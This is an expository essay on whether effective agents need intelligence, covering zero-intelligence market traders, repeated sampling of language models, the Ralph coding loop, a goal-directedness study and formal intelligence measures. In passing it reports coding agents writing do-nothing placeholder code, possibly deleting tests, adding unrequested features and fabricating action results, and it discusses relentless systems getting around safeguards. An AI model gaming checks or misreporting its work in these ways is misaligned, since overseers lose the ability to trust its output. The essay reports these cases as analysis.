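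If the 10-buyer trades with the 9-seller and the 8-buyer with the 3-seller, the gain is only 1 + 5 = 6. The rule against losses allows both trades because both are profitable. It even allows everyone to trade (10 with 9, 8 with 5, and 4 with 3), for a total gain of 5. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) uses a similar example, in which profitable but badly matched trades produce a third of the possible gain.

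Random bidding seldom leads to the trade between the 10-buyer and the 9-seller. If buyers bid at random between zero and their value, and sellers ask at random between their cost and 10, the 10-buyer bids above 9 only one time in ten, and that bid must also match or beat the 9-seller's ask. A random bid and ask from these two allow a trade 5% of the time, compared with 35% for the 10-buyer and the 3-seller.

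Competition makes the bad trade even rarer. Suppose everyone names a new price in each round, and the highest bidder trades with the lowest asker if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The 9-seller can then trade only when every remaining seller with a lower cost asks for more than the 9-seller. In the first round, the 10-buyer and the 9-seller trade about once in 1,400 attempts. The chance rises if the 3-seller leaves early, but if rounds continue until no profitable trade remains, these two trade with each other in only about 1% of markets. The market reaches the full gain of 10 about 98% of the time, and its average efficiency is 99%.

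No trader knows who should trade with whom. Buyers who value the good more tend to bid more only because they draw their bids from a wider range, and the auction gives priority to high bids.

Without the rule against losses, bids no longer depend on value, so the 4-buyer is as likely to bid 9 as the 10-buyer is. If the traders continue until all three units are sold, the total gain is (10 + 8 + 4) − (3 + 5 + 9) = 5, or 50% of the maximum, whoever trades with whom.

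### How much each rule contributes

*What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?* (Gode and Sunder, 1997) examined which auction rules produce the high efficiency. One way to study the rule that the highest bid wins is to consider a market with one item that costs its seller nothing, one buyer who values it at 1, and a huge crowd of buyers who each value it at a smaller amount *v*. If the seller chose a buyer by lottery, someone in the crowd would almost certainly get the item, and efficiency would be close to *v*, which could be almost zero.

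Everyone now bids at random between zero and their own value, and the highest bid wins. The crowd is so large that somebody in it will bid almost *v*. The keenest buyer wins only by bidding more than that, which happens with probability 1 − *v*. Otherwise the item goes to someone in the crowd, at a loss of 1 − *v* compared with the best outcome. The expected loss is the probability of this mistake times its size, or *v*(1 − *v*). This is at most a quarter, when *v* is one half, so average efficiency cannot fall below 75%.

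This works because serious mistakes are unlikely. If the other buyers hardly want the item, they bid too low to win often, and if they want it nearly as much as the keenest buyer does, little is lost when one of them gets it. According to Sunder, letting sellers as well as buyers name prices raises the minimum to 81%.

Random traders also do better when the market runs for repeated rounds. With one buyer who values an item at 1 and one seller whose cost is zero, a random bid is at least as high as a random ask only half the time, so a market that closed after one round would achieve 50% of the possible gains from trade on average. If the two can keep making offers, they will eventually trade.

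People do worse under less helpful rules. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat describe a 1948 experiment by the economist Edward Chamberlin, in which buyers and sellers met at random and haggled in pairs. Prices were volatile, and the traders missed some of the available gains. Smith's main change was to make bids, asks and trades public.

### Where random trading falls short

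High efficiency does not guarantee equilibrium prices. Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium unless supply and demand are roughly symmetrical, meaning that sellers' costs rise from one unit to the next about as steeply as buyers' values fall. They could predict the size of the gap from probability theory alone.

*Time Matters* (2021) mentions one case in which the symmetry fails, a flat supply curve, where every seller has the same cost. Suppose ten sellers each have a cost of 5 and only three buyers want the good, at values of 10, 8 and 6. Competition among real sellers should push the price down to about 5. Random sellers never ask for less than 5 and nearly always ask for more, so the average price has to be higher. Efficiency is still 100% as long as trading continues until all three buyers have bought, because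 it doesn't matter which seller each one buys from.

Cliff and Bruten's alternative was a slightly smarter program called Zero Intelligence Plus, or ZIP, which adjusts its profit margin in response to what other traders do. A ZIP seller raises its asking price if a rival has just sold for more, and lowers it if buyers have turned down a rival's cheaper offer. Each adjustment moves the price only part of the way to its new target, so that one unusual trade doesn't change it too much. ZIP traders behaved much more like people than the random traders did.

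Their advantage was greatest in *profit dispersion*, which measures how far traders' profits are from what they would each earn at the equilibrium price. Niu and Parsons report that ZIP traders reduced it by a factor of about ten in some markets. According to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019), Gode and Sunder had recommended profit dispersion over efficiency as a sign of traders' intelligence, because efficiency barely distinguished their random programs from people.

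Gjerstad and Shachat deny that random traders' prices converge. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. Random traders' prices tend to approach equilibrium during each period, because the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs usually trade first and leave. But when a new period begins, those traders return and prices are as erratic as before. A program that used past offers to estimate each price's chance of success, then chose the price with the highest expected profit, had a standard deviation of 1.74, almost the same as people's. So steady prices seem to require a little learning.

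### Does the no-loss rule belong to the market?

The 1993 paper treated the ban on losses as part of the market's discipline, like a rule that people must be able to pay for what they buy. It concluded that people's motives and mental abilities had an effect of "second-order magnitude at best". Gjerstad and Shachat object that no real market could enforce such a ban. An exchange can stop a buyer who has only 50 from bidding 60, but it can't stop that buyer from bidding 20 for something worth only 8 to them, because it doesn't know what the thing is worth to the buyer. Avoiding such a loss is up to the trader, so Gjerstad and Shachat count it as a form of rationality. Tubaro agrees that "zero intelligence" is a misleading name.

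They are right about this. The ban on losses accounts for the whole difference between 78% and 99%, so the rules of the auction are not enough on their own. But the rationality involved is very slight. The program compares two numbers, and the experimenters supply one of them by telling it what the good is worth. Outside the laboratory, a company bidding for an oilfield has to estimate how much oil is there, which may take a lot of puzzle-solving.

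Sunder now describes the traders as having "the judgment to avoid losses" and calls random choice within such limits an extremely weak pursuit of self-interest. Most of the original result holds despite this concession. A group can allocate goods almost perfectly even when its members can do nothing more difficult than refuse a losing trade.

### Whose goal is it?

No trader in these markets is trying to maximise the total gain. If a random trader has a goal of its own, the obvious one is to avoid losses. But the program cannot offer a losing price, so it cannot fail at this, and its success isn't evidence of ability.

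Making a profit is a fairer test, and random traders do poorly at it against better opponents. Niu and Parsons describe experiments by Tesauro and Das in which ZIP and another learning program outperformed random traders in mixed markets. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman considered markets in which every trader already used the best of a small set of random strategies. A program that learned by trial and error could still find more profitable strategies.

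A strategy that is good for a trader can also be bad for the market. In 1990 the Santa Fe Institute held a tournament for 30 trading programs, with prizes based on profit. The winner let the others negotiate, waited until a bid and an ask were close together, and then took the deal. This worked well as long as most programs did something else. When the organisers let profitable programs become more common, the waiting program eventually made up most of the market, and efficiency fell because too few traders were left to do the negotiating it relied on.

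The market as a whole is a better candidate for an effective but unintelligent agent. It responds to bids and asks by matching traders, and it can fail, as it did in the fourth market when losses were allowed. The goal of maximising the gains from trade is really the designer's, though someone choosing between two auction designs might find it useful to treat each as having that goal, just as people treat a thermostat as having a goal. If the designer chose the rules after working out what they would do, the puzzle-solving happened outside the market, as it does when an agent follows a clever adviser. Sunder suggests that double auctions may instead have evolved because they helped the societies that used them. The rules would then be more like the digger wasp's inherited routine, which nobody had to work out. Either way, the market is a weak example because it can only match buyers with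 sellers, so it succeeds in a very narrow range of environments.

Gode and Sunder's method is more useful here than their market example. They replaced the human traders with random programs, kept everything else the same, and found that the market was still nearly as efficient. The efficiency of a double auction is therefore poor evidence that its traders are clever. The same test gives a different result for Go, where a player who chose moves at random would lose to almost any beginner, so an expert's wins must come from the expert's ability rather than the rules.

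## Language models that keep trying

A market of random traders works because the traders can keep making offers and the auction's rules filter out most of the bad ones. Language models can succeed in a similar way. A model usually chooses each next word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. A program can run the model on a question a hundred times and keep an answer that passes a test. A *checker* is any process that distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones. It might be a set of software tests for computer code, and it was survival for the bacteria on the antibiotic plate.

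### How far repetition can go

Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent chance *p* of success, and the checker never makes a mistake. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 0.02, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds about 87% of the time. If *p* is one in a million, at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds only about 0.1% of the time.

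Deliberately varying the attempts helps only up to a point. According to *QuasiMoTTo* (2026), if each attempt keeps the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds cannot exceed *k* × *p*, however they are arranged. With a *p* of 0.02 and 50 attempts, this limit is 100%, while independent attempts have a 64% chance of success. But for the one-in-a-million problem, the limit for 1,000 attempts is still 0.1%. Solving it requires something that raises *p*, such as a hint or a better model.

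Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave an early demonstration that a weaker model with many attempts can beat a stronger one with few. They used SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems that people had reported in software projects. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% in 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. Repetition could also save money. With the same supporting software, five attempts by the cheap model solved more problems than one attempt by either of two expensive models:

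| Model | Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

The 56% figure depends on having a good checker. The benchmark comes with tests that show whether a repair works, but a programmer facing a new bug may not have a test that detects it.

Repetition also did little for models that were too weak. On problems from programming competitions, the Pythia models solved none in 10,000 attempts. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. If all the problems had been equally hard for Gemma-2B, it would have solved 86%, according to the formula. It solved far fewer because a low average can come from a few problems that the model sometimes solves and many that it almost never solves.

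*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a set of 128 maths problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the problems. Adding a second model helps less than one might hope, because different models tend to get stuck on the same problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's success rates on individual problems correlated at 0.80 with those of Gemma-7B.

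Differences in difficulty between problems also explain why extra attempts keep solving a few more of them. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added. Improvement across a whole set of problems is much slower, which *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes to a long tail of problems with very low success rates.

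Which of two models does better can therefore depend on how many attempts they get. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that training can raise a model's success rate in one attempt but lower it over many. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it always solves one and never the other. Its average success rate rises from 10% to 50% with one attempt per problem, but falls from nearly 100% to 50% with 100 attempts per problem.

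### When the checker makes mistakes

Now suppose the checker passes every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If *p* is 0.02, then 1,000 attempts produce about 20 right answers and 980 wrong ones, of which 49 pass. Only 20 of the 69 accepted answers are right, so the first accepted answer is right about 29% of the time, however many attempts the program allows. More attempts only make it more likely that an answer passes. With ten attempts, an answer passes about half the time, and the program ends up with a right answer about 15% of the time. With 100 attempts, an answer almost always passes, and the program ends up with a right answer about 29% of the time, which is the most it can achieve.

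In general, if the checker passes a share *f* of wrong answers, the ceiling is *p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)). A better checker raises the ceiling, from 29% to 91% if *f* falls from 5% to 0.2%. A better model also raises it. With the original checker and a *p* of 0.5, the first accepted answer would be right 95% of the time. A poor checker is therefore much more harmful to a weak problem-solver than to a strong one.

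In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same effect with real checkers. They let models attempt short programming tasks until a solution passed the usual tests, then checked that solution with more thorough tests. Weaker models' accepted solutions failed the thorough tests more often. Many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Most of the wrongly accepted solutions came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would have helped.

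If wrong answers do harm, too much persistence can be worse than giving up. Stroebl and colleagues gave each model a point for a correct solution and deducted points for a faulty one that passed the tests. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more, and it was sometimes zero when the deduction for faulty solutions was large. If many attempts at a problem have failed, the problem is probably hard for the model, so an answer that finally passes is more likely to have faults the tests missed.

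Mathematical proofs are an exception, because a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes perfect, general checkers as rare, and most questions have nothing like one. A common substitute is majority voting, which picks the model's most frequent answer and so misses a right answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts. Brown and colleagues found that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at maths problems increased from 100 to 10,000 per problem, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when voting or another model's scores determined the final answer, the share of final answers that were right rose by less than one percentage point, to about 41%.

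Asking other AI models to judge the answers has a similar weakness. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one set of maths problems got past at least six of eight AI judges. Adding judges can also lower the share of accepted answers that are right. If one judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, while a majority of many judges accepts 90% and 40%, the majority accepts an eighth more right answers but a third more wrong ones. Real AI judges met the condition for this drop on the maths problems, but not on a set of science questions.

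### The Ralph loop

In the experiments described so far, every attempt started from nothing. In July 2025, the programmer Geoffrey Huntley described a loop in which each attempt builds on the last (*Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*). The loop runs a coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands, and gives it the same written instructions every time it finishes. Huntley named the loop Ralph after a dim boy in *The Simpsons*.

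The agent starts each round with no memory of earlier ones, but it can read the files they left behind. Huntley recommends starting fresh because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and performs worse as that text accumulates. Ralph therefore does one task per round. It picks the most important item from a to-do list, writes the code, tests it, saves the result and updates the list.

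Huntley's *i ran Claude in a loop for three months* describes the loop's main product, a programming language called "cursed" that replaces the usual keywords with Gen Z slang, such as "based" for "true". The loop produced a working compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, for Mac, Linux and Windows, along with half-finished add-ons for text editors and an incomplete library of standard functions. *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026) reports that Ralph built the language three times, in C, then Rust, then Zig.

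The loop needed a lot of help. Before it started, Huntley worked out detailed specifications in conversation with a model. While it ran, he watched for recurring mistakes and added instructions to prevent them. Several times he threw away the to-do list and had Ralph write a new one. He relied on tests and the compiler's error checks to reject bad code. The tests had to run quickly, because slow ones meant fewer rounds. He also asked Ralph to write down why each test mattered, so that it wouldn't delete the test in a later round.

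Ralph still sometimes missed an existing function when it searched the code, and wrote it again. It also wrote placeholders that compiled but did nothing useful, which Huntley attributed to models being trained to produce code that compiles. Some mornings he woke to a project that no longer compiled and that Ralph could not repair. The specification also gave one keyword two conflicting meanings, which he took a month to notice. More rounds could not have fixed this error, because Ralph was following its instructions.

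Ralph can also run for too long. Dex reports that a loop left running may add bizarre features nobody wanted, such as encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In one experiment, one loop wrote specifications for a productivity app and another built it, while Dex read neither the specifications nor the code. The result was poor, and the specifications were badly wrong.

So Ralph is not a clear example of an effective but unintelligent agent. Huntley says the method cannot work without senior expertise, advises against using it on existing software, and expects it to get a new project about 90% done. Huntley therefore did some of the puzzle-solving, as a clever adviser does for an agent that follows the advice. The model also did some, since it had to write programs in a language that did not exist during its training.

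A larger project shows more clearly what limits persistence. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the core of the Linux operating system. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of computing. Carlini ran each agent in a loop because, he said, a model given a long problem does part of it and then stops to wait for a person (quoted in InfoQ, 2026). He warned that the checker had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. The finished compiler produced slow code, and when Carlini tried to improve it, new features and repairs often broke things that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

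Software companies soon built such loops into their products. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding agent Claude Code gained a command for recurring loops in March 2026, and that several agents gained commands to keep working towards a stated goal that spring. Developers recommend a separate checker, a spending limit and a clear condition for stopping. They complain of agents that endlessly attempt a repair and of checkers that approve work without really testing it.

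There is little systematic evidence that the loops help. Lulla and colleagues found that the claimed benefits rested on anecdotes and companies' own figures. They found signs of loops in only 217 of 36,710 software projects, though a loop run on someone's own computer may leave no trace in the project's files.

### Relentlessness and judgement

Huntley joked that running an agent in a loop is perhaps both the most high-IQ and most low-IQ thing to do. Raymond Arnold, a writer on LessWrong, separates the qualities that this joke combines. His *"Intelligence" → "Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness"* proposes the second phrase as a name for what makes a superintelligent AI dangerous. Being relentless means being persistent. Resourcefulness is the ability to find many possible resources and use them in unusual ways in new situations. Creativity is the ability to see a situation in an entirely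 new way, which suggests new types of approach.

Arnold thinks that language models do difficult intellectual work without much of any of these, because they have a lot of knowledge and are good at connecting it to what someone wants. If so, people might get useful work from AI systems that are not relentless. Such systems could be safer, because a relentless system tries one approach after another, and one of them may get around a safeguard even if the system wasn't trying to. Arnold suggests using narrower systems that already have the skills for particular tasks.

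The phrase comes from the startup investor Paul Graham. His essay *Relentlessly Resourceful* (2009) argued that being relentless is enough only "in a few mostly uninteresting domains". Elsewhere the difficulties are new, so people don't know how hard the next one will be and have to keep trying new things. Graham did not think being relentlessly resourceful was the recipe for writing or painting, where the main obstacle is inside the person doing the work. Arnold added "creative" to the phrase partly to cover such cases.

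The repeated-attempt formula shows why it is hard to tell whether more attempts will solve a problem. After 100 failed attempts, *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is probably below 3%, since a higher value would give that many failures less than 5% of the time. But a problem with a *p* of 0.5% would produce 100 failures in a row about 61% of the time, and a one-in-a-million problem almost always would. A few hundred more attempts would probably solve the first problem but would be wasted on the second. Counting failures can't distinguish the two, so the solver has to learn something from how the attempts failed.

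Commenters on Arnold's proposal made a similar point. One said that relentlessness ought to be easy to add by brute force, because a model can keep doing things, but that the bottleneck is discernment, or judging which attempts are worth pursuing. Another agreed that software around the model can easily make it persist, and thought models were already creative enough. A third said that models often get stuck trying increasingly hopeless things.

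In the terms used above, discernment is a checker built into the solver. The evidence on voting and AI judges supports the commenters, since models produced many right answers that these methods failed to pick out. One commenter thought improving discernment would be hard but would not need a breakthrough. People often start by analysing each case slowly and later judge by intuition, and developers could train models on many more examples of such judgements.

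One of Arnold's own stories fits this view. In a cinema where the film was too loud, Arnold began planning how to get every cinema to lower the volume, including how to change the incentives of the people in charge. Eventually Arnold thought to ask at the front desk, which worked. More ambitious ideas would not have helped, because Arnold needed to notice that a simple one was good enough.

Relentlessness can still be part of solving a puzzle. People normally learn the puzzle game *Baba Is You* by experimenting, but in an exercise Arnold runs, participants must plan a whole solution before making a move. Many say it can't be done, or try their first idea and fail. Those who succeed work through several hypotheses about how each unfamiliar element behaves until one makes sense. They also make repeated attempts, but in their heads, where they have to check each one themselves. Tests that penalise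 extra moves, such as ARC-AGI-3, discourage trial and error on the screen but not in the head.

### Measuring effort apart from ability

The commenters assumed that a model can easily be made to persist, but language models tested in early 2025 often stopped short of what they could do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to measure this separately from ability. They defined *goal-directedness* as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is:

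goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

A score of 1 means the model used its full ability, and 0 means it did no better than random choices. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average of 15 cm, and full use of its ability would give 17 cm. If the model reaches 16 cm, its score is 0.5. A model with little ability can still score 1 if it uses all of it.

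The difficult part is finding out what a model would achieve if it used its full ability. Everitt and colleagues divided larger tasks into small ones and tested each model on the small ones first. In the tower task, the model could measure simulated blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. Averaging 16 measurements would reduce the error to 2.5%. They recorded how accurately a model estimated heights when that was its only task, simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy, and compared them with the towers it actually built.

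All eight models took fewer measurements when height estimation was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Its towers were worse as a result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability.

Ability and goal-directedness were not closely related. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks when that was all it had to do. But it did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement, so its goal-directedness was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly for goal-directedness on the larger task, although they did not do it perfectly.

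The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property. Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence more directly by having a tower fall while the model was building it. The models that were more willing to rebuild it mostly scored higher on the other tasks, although the Gemini models did not fit this pattern. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of using its full ability.

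This method avoids a weakness of the grit questionnaires that West Point cadets filled in, because it relies on behaviour instead of self-description. However, a model might do badly on a larger task because it cannot combine the steps, though judging from the researchers' logs, the models nearly always seemed to have the right idea. The study was also limited to tasks involving blocks, and it left out models trained to reason at length because they often made up the results of their own actions. Newer models may behave quite differently.

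Still, this is good evidence that a system can have an ability and fail to use it for a goal it has been given, much like the pupil who could solve every problem on the maths paper but cannot start revising. The comparison holds only if the model really has the goal stated in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to give short answers or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measurement. A model that stops measuring for this reason may be pursuing a different goal quite effectively.

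## Three measures of machine intelligence applied to the cases

A model that writes that it should take more measurements, then builds the tower without them, has an ability it isn't using. Whether this makes it less intelligent depends on whether intelligence covers what an agent could do or only what it does. A one-sentence definition doesn't settle that, but three proposed measures are exact enough to apply to particular cases. Legg and Hutter average an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the outcome an agent produces with what chance would have produced. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle tests for AI, compares how much a system learns with how much knowledge and practice it needed.

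### An average over all environments

Legg and Hutter describe every situation as a repeated exchange of signals, in which the agent sends an action and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. In their Two Coins Game, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one, which wins half the time, but the player isn't told whether the coins are fair. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, guessing two wins 81% of the time and guessing one wins only 18%. A player who keeps count will soon switch to guessing two, while a player who guesses one out of habit will keep losing most rounds.

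Their formula for the intelligence of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its score. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program can describe and whose rewards add up to no more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen *reference machine*, which is in effect a programming language. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

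An invented example with three environments shows how the weights work. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, a press gives a reward only if it differs from the previous press, and the third environment is chess.

| Environment | K, in bits | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Switching pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
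| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores 0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.001, or about 0.04. The generalist scores 0.2 + 0.075 + 0.0001, or about 0.28, although it plays chess badly. A real program for chess would be far longer than ten bits, so mastering the game would add even less to the score.

Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple learner because the learner can exploit at least some pattern in a great many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess. The learner keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. It takes that action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Small improvements raise its score further. If it also remembers its own last action, it can succeed in an environment that rewards switching actions. If it looks two steps ahead, it can cope with a playground slide, where climbing brings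 no reward but sliding down brings 16 times as much as resting at the bottom.

The agent isn't told in advance which environment it is in, so it can't score highly through skill at familiar tasks. It has to work out the rules from what it observes, as someone does with a matrix puzzle. Many rules fit any set of observations. After 2, 4, 6, 8 most people expect 10, but Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. People choose the simpler rule, and agents that do the same score higher because simple environments have the most weight in the formula.

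This preference can still lead to disaster in a particular case. In another of their games, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes one at a time, asks "Yes or No?", and hands over the note after each yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive. Averaging over many environments keeps such luck from affecting the score much.

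So although the one-sentence definition mentions only goals, the formula brings in a good deal of puzzle-solving.

### Three difficulties with the formula

Nobody can calculate K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest one for its job would require checking every shorter program, but some of these run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large sample of simulated environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts running time.

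José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure to build the C-Test, a set of letter sequences like those in IQ tests. An easier item is a, d, g, j, which continues with m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g because two sequences alternate. Legg and Hutter regard their own measure as an extension of this kind of test to environments where the agent can act. Without the actions, their measure would be a test of prediction puzzles. They object that the C-Test only requires the solver to observe and predict, while success in the world also depends on what one does.

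A deeper problem is that the scores depend on the choice of reference machine. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. But a change of ten bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024. In a language made for chess programmers, chess might take one bit, while the two button games take 11 and 12. The specialist in the table would then score 0.50 and the generalist 0.05.

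Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any program, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can. For the program that does nothing, this machine gives a very short description to an environment where any action leads to zero reward forever. The choice of machine can also give a very low score to AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter designed to get the top score. If AIXI's first move is to go left, someone can choose a machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment where going left leads to no reward and any other move leads to the maximum. Hibbard (2008) had shown that the measure is biased unless someone restricts the choice of machine.

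Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change with the machine, but expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. One possible safeguard is to accept only machines that need just a short translator to and from some standard machine, but as Leike and Hutter point out, someone still has to pick the standard. They call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and nothing in the proofs suggests that switching between ordinary programming languages would change how Deep Blue and the simple learner rank. But when two agents are close, as a cockroach and a Go program might be, there may be no answer to which ranks higher until someone picks a machine.

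The formula also doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses. An agent that tries a trillion moves and plays the best one gets the same score as an agent that sees the move at once, so exhaustive search counts as intelligence. AIXI is the extreme case. It considers every environment that fits its observations and every possible future in each, which no computer could do. Even then, it would not be the best agent for every job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI would have to discover facts about roads that a purpose-built system knows from the start.

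Legg and Hutter deliberately left computation out of their measure of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. This is a good argument against equating intelligence with efficiency, but a less convincing reason to ignore computation altogether, since people who admire a clever solution usually admire how little searching it took.

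### Measuring a result in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from a single outcome instead of an average. It ranks all the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences, then finds what share of them are at least as good as the one that happened. The smaller the share, the greater the *optimization power*, which the logarithm converts into bits:

optimization power = log₂(1 / share)

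For example, suppose someone wants to arrange eight books on a shelf in order of height. Only one of the 40,320 possible arrangements is perfect, so achieving it scores log₂(40,320), or 15.3 bits. Seven arrangements have just one pair of neighbouring books the wrong way round. Each scores 12.3 bits, because only those seven and the perfect one are at least as good, which is 1 in 5,040 arrangements. A random arrangement usually scores one or two bits.

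This measure requires knowing what the agent wants. After any 30 coin tosses, someone could suppose that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore assumes a goal only when doing so makes future events easier to predict, after allowing for the complexity of the assumption. A coin that always lands heads doesn't pass this test either, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as well as "it wants to land heads". The test is a stricter version of the rule that an agent must be able to fail at its goal.

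The number of bits also depends on which outcomes someone counts as possible. If the books could have ended up anywhere in the room, and not just on the shelf, perfect order on the shelf is a much smaller share of the possible outcomes, so it counts for more bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's work raised this problem, which resembles the one with the reference machine, soon after he proposed the measure.

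Bits measure the size of the target, not the difficulty of the puzzle. In the comments under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky's follow-up, a reader called Toby compared two tasks. The first is to produce ten million binary digits with no two neighbours different. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a program of a few lines can do it. The second is to produce ten million digits that play as a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although the task is much harder.

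Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people see the solution at once. It would be harder for a searcher that changes digits at random and is told only whether each attempt is right or wrong. The reply is correct, but it means a high score is poor evidence of puzzle-solving unless we also know how the agent found the answer.

Another commenter objected that the measure ignores the number of attempts. Someone who shuffles the eight books tens of thousands of times and stops when they happen to be in order scores the same 15.3 bits as someone who sorts them in a minute.

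### Ten billion dollars

In *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of an AI research institute, gives a reason not to equate optimization power with intelligence. If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he would become much better at achieving goals in a wide range of environments, but he doubts anyone would say his intelligence had gone up. He therefore follows Yudkowsky in dividing optimization power by the resources used, and defines intelligence as *efficient cross-domain optimization*, where "cross-domain" means that the agent succeeds at many kinds of task.

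A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested instead that wealth lets people outsource intelligence, since someone can buy a phone that clever engineers designed. But this example supports Muehlhauser's conclusion, because the intelligence belongs to the engineers, as it does when a dictator orders a dam.

Dividing success by resources is a poor correction, however, because success rarely grows in proportion to resources. If Muehlhauser could achieve 20 bits with $10,000 and 30 bits with $10 billion, his bits per dollar would fall by a factor of more than 600,000. By this measure the gift would have made him less intelligent, which is no more plausible than its making him more intelligent. Counting only the money he spends helps a little, since he could leave most of it unspent, but every expensive project would still lower his score.

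The economist Robin Hanson criticised the division early on, and Yudkowsky conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that it was "very naive". He compared a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably much better designed. The best of *N* random guesses typically reaches about log₂(*N*) bits, which is about 40 bits for a trillion guesses. If each guess takes one operation, the first mind does no better than random guessing. Matching the second mind by guessing would take about a trillion times as many operations as the first mind used.

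Hanson proposed using a *production function*, which describes how output on a task changes with each input. An economist might find that a second computer helps a research team greatly but a tenth hardly helps at all. Yudkowsky doubted that this could apply to a whole mind. Economists compare unlike inputs by their market prices, but prices depend on somebody judging what things are worth, and good judgement is part of what the function is meant to measure. Using speed as the only resource doesn't work either. Richard Kennaway, commenting on MinibearRex's *Seq Rerun: Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), first suggested bits per second, then noticed that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent.

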